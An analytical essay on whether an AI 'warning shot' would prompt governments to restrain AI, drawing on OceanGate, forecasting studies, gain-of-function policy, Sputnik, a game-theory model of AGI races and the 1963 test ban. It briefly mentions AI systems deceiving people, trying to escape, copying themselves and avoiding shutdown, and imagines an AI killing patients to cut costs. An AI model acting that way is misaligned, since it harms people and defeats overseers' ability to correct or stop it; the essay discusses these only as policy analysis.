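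A company can fail to act on a warning even when it has installed instruments to detect one. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe OceanGate, which took paying passengers to the Titanic wreck in a carbon-fibre submersible. The company answered its critics by pointing to its hull sensors. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in hull strain. Nobody at OceanGate treated this as an emergency. The submersible made several more deep dives without trouble, then imploded in June 2023, killing everyone on board.

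Yudkowsky and Soares blame the OceanGate disaster on the lack of a mature theory of carbon-fibre hulls, with which the company would have known which readings were dangerous. They say that AI developers understand their own measurements even less. But OceanGate's director of marine operations warned in January 2018 that repeated dives could damage the hull and that monitoring wouldn't be enough, and the company fired him. Better theory might not have helped, since the person who recognised the danger had no power to stop the dives.

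### Elmore's hospitals

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks that a disaster serves as a warning only to people who have already learned what it would mean. She imagines an AI system that runs the machines in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients because it has judged that this would minimise costs and suffering.

The news would come out one hospital at a time. One hospital would report a power cut, and another would blame a bad firmware update because that was an IT worker's best guess. Hospital lawyers would look for explanations that protected their clients. Commentators would discuss the poor state of medical technology, and a victim's family might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have settled on another explanation or lost interest. Some people would not believe the investigators, and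 others might debate whether such patients should be kept alive at all. People would treat a similar story a year later as old news.

She contrasts this with her own reaction to ChatGPT. She had followed debates among linguists about whether computers could ever master human language, and she knew that nobody had programmed the rules of grammar into ChatGPT. When she saw it hold a conversation, she concluded that AI beyond human level would arrive in her lifetime, though millions of other people saw the same thing and did not conclude this. She left her job in another field and set up PauseAI US within months.

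Elmore invented the hospital story and chose its details to make attribution hard. A single AI system that stopped every ventilator in a country at midnight would be much easier to trace. Still, her story is a fair picture of how the facts of an accident come out. Advocates can't predict which accident will happen, so Elmore wants them to teach a general attitude instead of particular scenarios: when an AI system does something dangerous that nobody understands, stop and investigate. People can hold that view without understanding how a neural network works.

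Elmore also objects on moral grounds to colleagues who tell her that "we just have to hope for warning shots". Her work is meant to prevent disasters, and she finds it callous to look forward to one because it would make campaigning easier. One reader replied that campaigners can instead hope for windows of opportunity, meaning any time when the public and policymakers are unusually attentive, for whatever reason. The reader added that people who expect attention to come in bursts should plan differently from people who expect slow persuasion. Elmore agreed and said this didn't conflict with her view, since a campaign that has done no groundwork can't use a burst of attention. She therefore has little disagreement with the advocates of preparation, except that she puts more effort into reaching the public and less into drafts and contacts.

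### Getting used to it

Repeated warnings can also lose their effect. Gwern borrows the idea of "normalization of deviance" from the study of industrial accidents. When a fault causes no disaster, people who have reasons to carry on conclude that it was never dangerous. After an explosion or a plane crash, investigators find a long series of such faults behind it.

In *The Lemoine Effect*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe how this might happen with AI. They name the effect after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. In their account, the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early, and others correctly dismiss it because current systems aren't good enough for it to be true. The alarm is then hard to raise again, even after systems improve, because everyone remembers it as foolish.

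In science fiction, a machine that claims to have feelings is usually a turning point. When real chatbots made such claims, developers instructed them to be more noncommittal. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think those models were conscious, but they argue that everyone had expected this warning sign to be much clearer than it was. They found the first cases of AI systems deceiving people or trying to escape equally unimpressive. Elmore once thought that AI systems copying themselves without human help would be the last good warning, and she believes that this warning has already passed.

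Habituation may be worse with current AI for two reasons. New models bring large improvements every few months, so someone who only glances at the headlines sees steady progress and no particular moment to react to. People also worry about different things. Concerns at a protest in London in early 2026 ranged from human extinction to the loss of human creativity, so an event that confirmed one group's fears might mean little to another.

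All of this is plausible, but it rests on anecdotes. Dismissing Lemoine's claim was probably right. The effect does harm only if people keep dismissing such claims after the evidence has changed, and nobody has shown that they do. The research on focusing events that DeLeo and colleagues cite suggests the opposite, that windows tend to open as experience of a problem builds up.

### Eight conditions for a useful warning

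A framework published on LessWrong in 2026 combines these doubts into eight conditions:

- Likely: the event is plausible, given what is known now.
- Timely: it happens early enough for governments to prevent something worse.
- Visceral: it makes a strong impression.
- Sudden: it happens over a short enough period for people to experience it as a moment.
- Unexpected: it contradicts what its audience believed.
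- Attributed: people think AI caused it, whether or not AI did.
- Backlash: it makes people hostile to further AI development.
- Response available: a well-formed policy exists, with well-placed advocates.

Its creators want the development of more capable AI to stop immediately. They mark each kind of event as a pass, a fail or uncertain on every condition except the last.

Someone could start a pandemic with a chatbot's help. This is likely enough to worry about, because AI systems already increase the number of people who could develop a dangerous pathogen. Developers' safeguards are imperfect, and nobody can reliably safeguard a model that anyone can download and modify. The pandemic would also be visceral, sudden and unexpected. Everyone noticed Covid-19, which caused between 15 and 35 million excess deaths.

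It is less certain that a warning would come in time. A severe pandemic could leave governments with no capacity for anything else while AI companies carried on almost as before. The period in which a warning could have helped might then pass before governments could act.

Attribution is the first serious obstacle. Scientists still dispute where Covid-19 came from and where the 1918 influenza began. If someone used AI to make a pathogen, scientists would have to establish both that a person made it and that AI made an important difference, and the pathogen might carry no trace of either. The best evidence would be the AI developer's record of the conversations. But developers may keep such records only if their software flagged a conversation as dangerous, and software that failed to block the request may also have failed to flag it. The developer might also prefer to keep quiet. The culprit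 could have spread the work over several accounts and models, or used a model that nobody monitors.

Even if investigators succeeded, a backlash against AI would be doubtful, because scientists would probably be using AI to design the vaccine and to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Governments could reasonably conclude that they needed more AI in medicine. The most readily available responses would be stockpiles, better ventilation and wastewater monitoring, which are sensible but don't limit AI. Governments have done surprisingly little even of this since Covid-19, and Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar complaint about research that makes viruses more dangerous. So the event that people most often imagine as a warning shot would have a large impact but meet almost none of the other conditions for changing AI policy.

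Military uses of AI fail as warnings for other reasons. The American armed forces have used Maven, an AI system that helps identify targets, for years, and about 80,000 personnel now have it. Much of what it does is secret, it spread gradually, and the soldiers who use it see mainly benefits. Armed robots are more visceral, but when Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines in April 2026, the press covered it as defence-industry news. Robots suppressing a crowd in a wealthy democracy might shock people more, though they might blame the police or the manufacturer rather than AI developers. Much better drone software could alarm generals, but they would probably respond by buying it.

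An attack on critical infrastructure comes closest to being a clear warning. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security world remember it. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline did no physical damage, but it led to fuel shortages and panic buying in the south-eastern United States, and the White House stepped in. Disruption to daily life evidently matters more than technical sophistication. An AI attack would also be easier to attribute than a pandemic, since an AI agent's speed can give it away. But cyberattacks are already common, so people may be used to them. The warning could also backfire, because the obvious response to an AI attack is AI defence. If the attacker were a hostile state, the public would be angry at that state rather than worried about AI.

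The method makes every event look unpromising because it considers events one at a time and requires each to meet every condition. Say an event has an 80 percent chance of meeting each of the seven graded conditions. If the conditions were independent, it would meet all seven 21 percent of the time. But only one event has to succeed, and with five such events the chance that at least one does is 69 percent. With a 50 percent chance on each condition, the figure for five events is only 4 percent. Real events aren't independent, since the same habits of mind affect all of them, and the framework's creators concede that society might recognize the danger without a sudden event. The grades give good reasons not to rely on any particular event, but they are less informative about whether at least one will succeed.

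### What sceptics said would move them

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study in April and May 2023 in which sceptics said that AI disasters killing 100,000 people would barely change their estimates of AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and published a peer-reviewed version in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The study followed a tournament in which specialists and generalists argued for four months without either side persuading the other (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

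The new study brought together 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting world events. The participants read, forecast and debated over eight weeks, with the median sceptic spending 80 hours and the median worried expert 31. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse by 2100, while the median worried expert gave a 25 percent chance. By the end, the median estimates were 0.12 percent and 20 percent.

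The participants then looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the strongest candidates was a finding, by METR or a similar group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, that a system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. According to a later summary, this would have raised the sceptics' estimate from about 0.1 percent to 1 percent. Demonstrations moved the sceptics more than theory did. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning whether such a finding had been made would on average close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried expert.

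The expected change is so small partly because of arithmetic. In the study's example, a sceptic starts at 1 percent and sees a 20 percent chance of some alarming event. If it happens, her estimate rises to 3.37 percent, and if it doesn't, her estimate falls to 0.41 percent. The weighted average (0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41) is 1 percent, as it must be if her beliefs are consistent. A warning can raise her estimate sharply only if she thought it unlikely, and every year without one should lower her estimate slightly.

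In answering the question about 100,000 deaths, the sceptics were estimating the chance of catastrophe after everything that would follow the disaster, including the response. A sceptic who expected governments to react strongly could therefore be horrified and still barely change her estimate. Six of the worried experts lowered their estimates during the study, and three of them gave a similar reason, that policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. A sceptic with a low estimate may still support action. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

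Much of the disagreement was about timing. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups were much closer on the next thousand years. According to the institute's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the sceptics saw a 30 percent chance of a severely bad outcome in that period and the worried experts 40 percent. A deadly accident with a limited system would show that AI can kill people, which the sceptics already believed, but it wouldn't necessarily persuade them that superintelligence was near.

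Each group also found it informative to ask whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. This resembles the smoke-filled room, although Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would treat a respected peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. Either way, a warning that convinced a few respected sceptics might lead them to convince others whom the event itself had not moved. But none of the 22 participants took part as a policymaker, so the results are weak evidence of how a government would react.

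The debate would benefit most from forecasts of smaller events, such as a serious but limited AI disaster in the next few years. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent is for catastrophe. *AI Fire Alarm Scenarios* offers one person's guesses about possible alarms, including a 20 percent chance that AI companies spending $100 billion a year on computing would be a valid alarm and a 10 percent chance that it would be a false one. These guesses are too rough to plan around, and spending rises gradually, so it has the same problem as other gradual signs.

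### How much depends on the speed of progress

The claim that no system will fail early depends more than the others on a sudden jump in ability. Without a jump, it holds only if systems learn to hide their goals before they become good at much else. If abilities grow over several years and remain uneven, some system will probably attempt something it can't finish, and someone will probably catch it. Whether that happens in time also depends on how long governments take to act. The test ban took another ten months after the missile crisis, even though four years of talks had already taken place. A warning six months before the point of no return would have been too late for a treaty like that, however gradually the danger had grown.

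People can fail to recognize a warning however fast AI progresses. The students in the smoky room would have had the same trouble if the smoke had built up over a week. But slower progress gives investigators more incidents to study, and after the third hospital incident somebody might check the AI first. Elmore expects the public to care less each time, but investigators and regulators could still learn from each incident.

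Unlike the problem in the first claim, habituation gets worse as progress becomes more gradual. Someone who holds both views can explain in advance why a warning will fail at any speed of progress, either because people have no time to react or because change is so gradual that they stop noticing it. Each explanation could be right in some circumstances, but together they are hard to disprove, which is a reason to examine them separately.

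These arguments also omit the possibility that progress is gradual for specialists but sudden for everyone else. Most people look at a technology only now and then, so steady progress can still shock them. By the autumn of 1957, most Americans were vaguely aware that the Soviet Union had atomic and hydrogen bombs and had tested an intercontinental missile that August, but none of this made a deep impression until Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, went into orbit in October. ChatGPT had a similar effect on many people who hadn't followed the research behind it. The United States responded to Sputnik, though, by speeding up its own missile and space programs.

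## The case that a warning would not lead to restraint

Even if a serious AI incident happens early enough to matter and governments accept that AI caused it, they could still do nothing, tackle a different problem, or decide that they need more powerful AI of their own. Several of the writers most worried about AI expect one of these outcomes. Their main evidence is what governments did about dangerous virus research after Covid-19.

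### Soares's argument from Covid

In early 2021 Nate Soares, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advised people in the effective altruism movement to do everything they could to make governments sensible about biological risks, because he saw this as a practice run for AI. By 2022 he thought the practice run had failed, and he concluded that warning shots probably wouldn't change much.

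He begins by arguing that Covid was a warning no government could have missed, because it killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars.

Soares also claims that one useful response, curbing gain-of-function research, would have been easy. This research alters viruses and other pathogens, sometimes making them deadlier or more contagious, to predict how they will evolve or to design vaccines. Governments fund much of it and could stop that part by withdrawing the money. Soares thought its only real defenders were half a dozen researchers who found it interesting.

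Yet he says advocates achieved "approximately nothing" despite a valiant effort. Governments had not come close to a global ban, or to any other measure that biosecurity specialists might prefer, and the United States kept funding the work.

AI is harder to restrain because companies expect to make enormous amounts of money from it and because the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. Soares reasons that governments that failed in the easier case will also fail with AI. Anyone who expects a warning to persuade governments to restrain AI has to explain why sensible advisers would have so much more influence in 2041 than they had in 2021.

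The weakest part of this argument is the claim that people tried hard. When readers asked Soares what the attempts had been, the clearest American example anyone offered was a push for pandemic preparedness funding. Advocates got some $30 billion into President Biden's Build Back Better bill, but the money was gone by the time the bill became the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. They had the contacts to get it included, but no public campaign to defend it against competing interests. A British reader remembered policy work in the same years as easy and effective. Much of the movement's work on biological risk also had aims other than banning gain-of-function research. If few people pushed for a ban, the lack of one is weaker evidence of how governments respond to warnings.

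### Virus research since 2022

Soares's account of American policy is also partly out of date. In 2022, a reader asked him whether he would change his mind if governments restricted gain-of-function research within a year. They didn't, but within four years the United States had stopped funding the most dangerous kind.

American governments had tried weaker measures before. In 2014 they paused some work with influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and a 2017 framework allowed funding to restart if a government panel reviewed the riskiest experiments (Reason, 2025). Another framework, in 2024, was supposed to clarify which experiments needed that review. Critics said these policies never stopped the most dangerous work. In August 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that such research continued "largely unfettered" around the world, though they noted that the US government seemed inclined to stop funding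 it.

By then President Trump had signed an executive order on the subject. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, responded a month later by ending its grants for risky gain-of-function research, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) set out the detailed rules in July 2026. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's head called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

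The policy lists seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, resist treatment or infect new species. Federal agencies may not fund research that aims at one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if the result could seriously harm society. They can fund a borderline project only if an independent panel finds that it falls outside the ban. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has campaigned against such work, welcomed the policy. He points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026) that it rules out experiments like those in which Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka adapted bird flu.

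The policy is a substantial step, but it does not ban the research. A footnote in it says that only a new statute could stop all such work by American organisations, including privately funded work, and the law firm Jones Day (2026) was still quoting that footnote in mid-November. For other countries, the policy only "encourages global cessation". In most cases it also does not restrict computational research, even when scientists use software to design new biological agents, though a group of officials will monitor what AI is making possible in biology. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that some supporters of tighter rules fear the policy's wording is too vague to tell scientists which studies the government will support.

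The new policy weakens two of Soares's premises, because governments can act against this research and the research has more defenders than he allowed. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology's objection that the rules would hamper the country's response to future outbreaks. The government overrode an organised scientific lobby, which is mildly encouraging for people who hope it could also override a commercial lobby.

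The policy appeared more than six years after the World Health Organization declared Covid-19 a pandemic, which is far too late to count as using a crisis window. It also followed a change of president, so what Kingdon calls the politics stream may have mattered more than the pandemic. If AI capabilities continue to improve every few months, a response that takes six years and applies in one country would be of little use.

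### Harder tasks that governments have managed

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who now leads the AI Futures Project, offered what he considered the only viable counterargument to Soares. He argued that governments are large, varied and a bit crazy, so they can fail at one task and succeed at another that is objectively harder, and that Covid is only one example of how they perform. The argument leaves some hope that a government would handle AI sensibly, especially after a warning, and he suggested the chance was perhaps 10 percent.

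He asked for cases in which a government had dealt well with something harder than Covid. People proposed the Y2K computer bug, the bans on biological and chemical weapons, the phase-out of CFC gases that damage the ozone layer, and the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

Most of these are limited as precedents because few people badly wanted what governments banned. Chemical weapons had not broken the stalemate in the trenches of the First World War, and industry had substitutes for CFCs. Nuclear weapons are the exception, since plenty of governments would have liked them. But non-proliferation suited both superpowers, which kept their own weapons and could put pressure on the countries they protected. An agreement to halt AI development would have to bind the leading countries. The Limited Test Ban Treaty did bind the superpowers, but it left them free to test underground.

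Rob Bensinger, who worked with Soares at MIRI, replied that Soares was not using Covid to prove that governments always fail. In his view, getting through the arrival of AGI safely is harder than anything governments have ever done, including their better work on nuclear weapons, Y2K and tracking asteroids. Relying on governments would therefore require some sign that advocates can get at least one of them to perform better than any government in history. Covid was probably the best chance to look for such a sign, he argued, and advocates could not even bring the response up to the standard of the Y2K effort.

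When critics accused Soares of expecting governments to be perfectly rational, Bensinger answered that companies aren't rational either. Soares only thought that the best companies are closer to good enough than the best governments are. Bensinger didn't want people to give up on governments altogether, because small improvements might help, but he preferred a plan that would still work if governments behaved badly.

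He also quoted Yudkowsky on why nuclear weapons are an easier case. Uranium isn't found everywhere, enriching it took advanced technology, and the great powers did not want the bomb to spread. Bombs also did not produce "streams of gold" that grew with their power, up to an unknown threshold at which they would ignite the atmosphere. AI does make money, and more capable AI has so far made more of it.

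Bensinger's reply shifts the argument from whether governments respond to warnings, which was Soares's original concern, to how much they would have to do. If safety requires officials to supervise difficult technical work for years and get nearly every decision right, the record after Covid is discouraging. A halt would require less skill, because officials can count chips and large training runs without understanding how to make a superintelligence safe, and a clumsy rule that stops too much would still work. Soares has said that he doesn't understand the view that governments need to do only something small or imprecise, but a halt would be large and imprecise, and governments have imposed rules like that before.

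### Someone to blame

*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, an early reply to the Covid comparison, uses nuclear power to argue that the response to a disaster depends on who gets the blame. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island caused no confirmed deaths, yet American regulation afterwards made new reactors uneconomic. Covid killed millions and changed much less. Most people regarded the pandemic as a natural event, the post argues, so there was no industry to punish. It predicts that governments would nearly shut down AI research if journalists and politicians could blame a big technology company for a disaster of that size.

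The post doesn't predict that they would do it well. It compares the likely response to the one that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, which included airport queues and a war in a country that wasn't behind them, but also a new security department and much larger budgets for the intelligence agencies.

American policy on gain-of-function research fits this explanation reasonably well. As the Washington Examiner notes, some people have come to blame such research for the pandemic. The strictest rules came after that belief had gained political support, but a new president might have imposed them for other reasons, so this is at best weak evidence for the explanation.

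Readers of the post raised several difficulties, including that a company is useful as a culprit only if people agree that it is guilty. As Elmore's hospital story illustrates, people might not agree until they have lost interest in the disaster.

The nuclear comparison has other weaknesses. A country can protect itself from reactor accidents largely by regulating its own reactors, but its rules do little to protect it from a pandemic or from an AI system built abroad. Politicians also find it easier to block an industry than to spend public money on preparedness, because voters tend not to notice growth that never happens. This favours restraint on AI, at least until the industry becomes so large that everybody would notice the lost growth.

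Another reader pointed out that American regulators had restricted civilian nuclear power while the weapons programme carried on. Similarly, the government might stop the public from buying powerful AI chips but leave the leading laboratories alone. Or the most advanced projects might close, and others might start later in secret or in another country. Superintelligence would then arrive later, possibly under the control of people who cared less about safety.

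### Learning the wrong lesson

A government can also respond energetically to the wrong danger. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if a terrorist used an AI system to help create a pandemic, AI companies might then ask to rush ahead with AI for pandemic defence. Better defences would save lives in the next attack, and a minister who had just lived through one would want them. But the policy would fund more capable AI systems, whose development people who fear superintelligence want to stop.

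Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that developers would learn the right technical lesson. They draw a comparison with the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft. They traced the fire to a probable cause, a silver-plated wire with worn insulation near a leaking coolant line, and worked out how the pure oxygen in the cabin had made it worse. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded.

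When an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually can't find the specific fault that caused it, so it retrains the model until the behaviour becomes rare. In August 2025 models still flattered and agreed with their users too much, months after well-publicised cases in which users had suffered psychosis or killed themselves. After a serious incident, a company could truthfully say that it had made a repeat much less likely. Regulators might accept this, although nobody would know what had caused the incident or whether a more capable model would do something worse.

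New laws could also make matters worse. One reader of *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* expected Congress to fund whatever safety research sounded useful to it, and possibly to outlaw a promising approach by accident. The same reader thought that many researchers would stop asking whether their work was right once it was legal, because they would come to see safety as paperwork. That last claim is speculative. It would also apply to most professions with safety rules, yet engineers who work under building codes still seem to care whether their bridges are safe.

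A response to an AI accident can be useful even if it does not address the accident's cause. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that advocates with allies in government could use a minor accident to get a ban on superintelligence, much as some American officials used the attacks of 11 September to get the Iraq war they already wanted. AI companies that want money for defensive systems could also use an accident to get it.

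### Sputnik

Sputnik is the usual example of a shock that sped up a race. A month after Sputnik, in November 1957, the Soviet Union launched a second satellite, carrying a dog. The United States tried to catch up in December, but its Vanguard rocket rose about a metre, fell back and exploded on live television.

The United States responded to Sputnik by competing with the Soviet Union rather than proposing that both sides build fewer rockets. It put its own satellite into orbit in January 1958 and set up a military research agency, now called DARPA, in February. By October it had a civilian space agency, NASA, and a law to fund more teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. For the next few years, politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but American spy satellite photographs of Soviet launch sites in the early 1960s showed that the United States was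 ahead.

Sputnik hurt nobody, but it alarmed Americans because it showed that a rival's technology worked. A government that learns of a rival's success naturally asks how to catch up. If the rival's technology had instead failed and killed people, the government would have at least some reason to ask whether to proceed. The AI warning most likely to start a race, as Sputnik did, is therefore a startling new capability, particularly if it appears in China and Washington had not expected it, or the other way round.

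Even so, a shock that speeds up one part of a rivalry need not prevent agreement on another. Talks on a nuclear test ban opened in Geneva about thirteen months after Sputnik, while the United States and the Soviet Union were still building missiles as fast as they could.

### Why a bigger disaster might not slow a race

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), the economist David Tan tries to show mathematically that an AI race would continue after a warning. He models two countries racing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy becomes the leader and the other becomes the follower, and a failure would be a catastrophe for both.

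The payoffs depend on five quantities:

- V is the value of a working AGI.
- π is the probability that the AGI is safe.
- S is the share of the value that goes to the follower. Tan expects it to be close to zero.
- D is what a catastrophe would cost each country.
- I is what the leader spends on deployment.

The two expected payoffs are then

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

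Both contain the term (1 − π)D, the expected cost of a catastrophe, because holding back gives the follower no protection from the leader's mistake. When a country compares leading with following, it subtracts one payoff from the other, and this term disappears:

Advantage of leading: (1 − 2S)πV − I

So the size of the disaster has no effect on the choice between leading and following. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

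In an example with invented numbers, the winner takes everything (S = 0), a working AGI is worth 100, deployment costs 10, and the AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe. A warning shot then convinces both countries that each would lose 500 rather than 200 in a catastrophe.

| | Before the warning (D = 200) | After the warning (D = 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's payoff | 80 − 40 − 10 = 30 | 80 − 100 − 10 = −30 |
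| Follower's payoff | −40 | −100 |
| Advantage of leading | 70 | 70 |

Before the warning, the leader expects to gain from deploying. Afterwards it expects to lose 30, but it deploys anyway because it would lose 100 by letting the other country go first. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for situations where AGI is valuable enough to make leading better than following but not valuable enough to justify the risk. In the example, leading is better than following once AGI is worth more than 12.5, however bad a disaster would be. For the leader to break even, AGI would have to be worth 62.5 before the warning and 137.5 after it. Expecting a worse disaster therefore enlarges the suicide region but does not weaken the incentive to race.

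This result covers only a warning about how bad a catastrophe would be. An accident would probably also make catastrophe seem more likely, and that probability doesn't cancel out, because the leader wins no prize if its AGI fails. If both countries lowered their estimate of safety from 80 percent to 50, the advantage of leading would fall from 70 to 40, and it would reach zero at 10 percent. A warning could therefore stop this race by itself, but only if it persuaded both countries that deployment had a 90 percent chance of ending in disaster.

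### When a warning speeds the race

Tan's result changes if each country thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. The heads of several AI companies have justified their work in roughly this way, saying that someone careless would otherwise build AGI first. The advantage of leading then includes an extra term, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". To calculate it, the harm from a catastrophe is multiplied by the difference between the probability a country gives to its own AGI being safe and the probability it gives to its rival's being safe.

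Suppose each country believes its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and the other's has a 60 percent chance, though they can't both be right. Before the warning, the premium is 0.2 × 200 = 40, which raises the advantage of leading from 70 to 110. After the warning, the premium is 100 and the advantage is 170. Greater fear of a catastrophe makes each country keener to keep AGI out of the other's hands, so the more worried a developer is, the stronger its reason to hurry.

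Tan doesn't discuss this, but it follows that the effect of a warning depends on whose system fails. An accident in the rival's laboratory confirms that the rival is careless and raises the premium. An accident at home might lower a country's confidence in its own system to 60 percent, the same as its confidence in the rival's. The premium would then vanish, and the advantage of leading would drop to 50. Each government has reason to publicise the other's accidents and hide its own, so the warnings that reach the public may tend to be those that speed up the race.

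### What liability would change

Tan concludes that a warning shot would help only if it changed the payoffs, and he proposes a financial penalty that only the leader would pay. Because the follower wouldn't pay it, the penalty would not cancel out when leading is compared with following. In the example, with a 20 percent chance of failure, a penalty of 350 payable on failure costs the leader 70 on average, which removes the whole advantage of leading.

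To make the leader as cautious as someone who cared equally about both countries, the penalty would have to equal the damage to both (2D, or 1,000 here). Tan admits that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe. He thinks the idea works best for severe accidents that people survive, and that a smaller penalty would still discourage some reckless deployment.

Nobody could collect the penalty after human extinction, so developers would deposit the money beforehand, in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. They would forfeit it if they deployed an AGI without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. This is stronger than the penalty in Tan's equations, which the leader pays only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe. If the forfeit were certain, a deposit of 70 would deter as much as a penalty of 350. But the deposit has to be larger than the prize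 for winning, and a government that expected to dominate the world might willingly forfeit it.

His other proposal is a "windfall clause", under which the winner agrees in advance to share part of its gains. If the follower received half the value of a successful AGI, nobody would gain by going first.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Winner-takes-all stakes are a strong assumption. If AGI were more like electricity, and a country that arrived a year late still got most of the benefit, there would be less reason to hurry. But if the follower got only a small share, the incentive to lead would remain. In the example, the advantage of leading is still 30 if the follower gets a quarter of the value. It disappears only when the follower's share reaches about 44 percent, because the cost of deployment is so small compared with the prize.

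What each country expects the other to do matters more. Tan compares deploying first with being beaten to it, but leaves out the possibility that neither country deploys and both get zero. Before the warning, a country in the example expects to gain 30 by deploying, so it would deploy even if it knew the other never would. After the warning, it expects to lose 30 by deploying, so it would wait if it were confident that the other would too. Although the warning changed nothing in Tan's comparison, it therefore makes mutual restraint stable.

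In a 2025 RAND paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon similarly found that two rivals can settle into cooperation when the expected harm from unsafe AGI exceeds the benefit of being first. Tan replies that their model describes countries deciding whether to start racing, whereas his describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. The countries may think this way, but a warning can change that belief, especially if both governments see the same accident and each knows that the other has seen it.

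When the racers are companies in one country, their government can forbid deployment without waiting for the companies' own incentives to improve. No such authority exists between countries. Tan's remedies face the same problem because his players are sovereign states, and somebody would have to hold their deposits and issue the certificates. A treaty with inspections and penalties could enforce restraint. A threat to attack any facility about to deploy an AGI, as MIRI's draft treaty would allow, could also enforce it, because the attack would harm only the leader in the race, but this would be more dangerous.

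Tan is sceptical of voluntary pauses but sees some value in monitoring. A country that can see its rival is years away from AGI has time to be careful. When AGI is close, the same information could make countries rush, because one that sees its rival about to win might deploy an unsafe system first. Monitoring would therefore do most to keep both countries from rushing if it began early, while neither was close to AGI.

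## Did the Cuban missile crisis bring about the 1963 agreements?

In June 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the hotline, a direct link between Washington and Moscow. The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed in August. The crisis probably explains the timing of the hotline agreement, but its part in the treaty is harder to establish. The Americans and British had proposed a draft of the treaty seven weeks before the crisis began, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did not accept its terms until eight months after the crisis ended.

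### Fallout, inspectors and two earlier crises

The campaign for a test ban began with fallout, the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion throws into the air. In 1954 an American bomb in the Pacific exploded with a force of 15 megatons, almost twice what the testers had expected. The dust fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one of its crew died. The three nuclear powers carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a short history with 65 declassified American documents. President Dwight Eisenhower complained to his advisers that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and thought offering to stop testing would improve the country's image.

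According to ADST (2016), a collection of American diplomats' recollections, the Soviet Union at first wanted a test ban as part of a larger disarmament agreement. In March 1958 it stopped testing and invited the other nuclear powers to follow. That summer, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect most tests. Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year, and treaty talks opened in October.

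The scientists had left one problem unsolved: a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, but the Soviets thought the inspectors would be spies. Their suspicion was reasonable, because Eisenhower valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed country. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

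The Americans also made the problem look worse than it was. After a series of underground tests in late 1958, Air Force analysts concluded that small Soviet earthquakes were far more common than the Geneva scientists had believed, so a treaty would need many more inspections. Soviet delegates rightly disputed the figures, but the analysts' work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years.

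By the spring of 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban all nuclear tests except small underground ones, which they would suspend while scientists improved the instruments for detecting them. Their leaders were to settle the number of inspections and the length of the suspension at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory. The summit failed, which ended the chance of an agreement.

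A crisis over West Berlin followed in 1961. The Soviet Union began testing again on 1 September, and the United States resumed underground tests two weeks later. In October the Soviets exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

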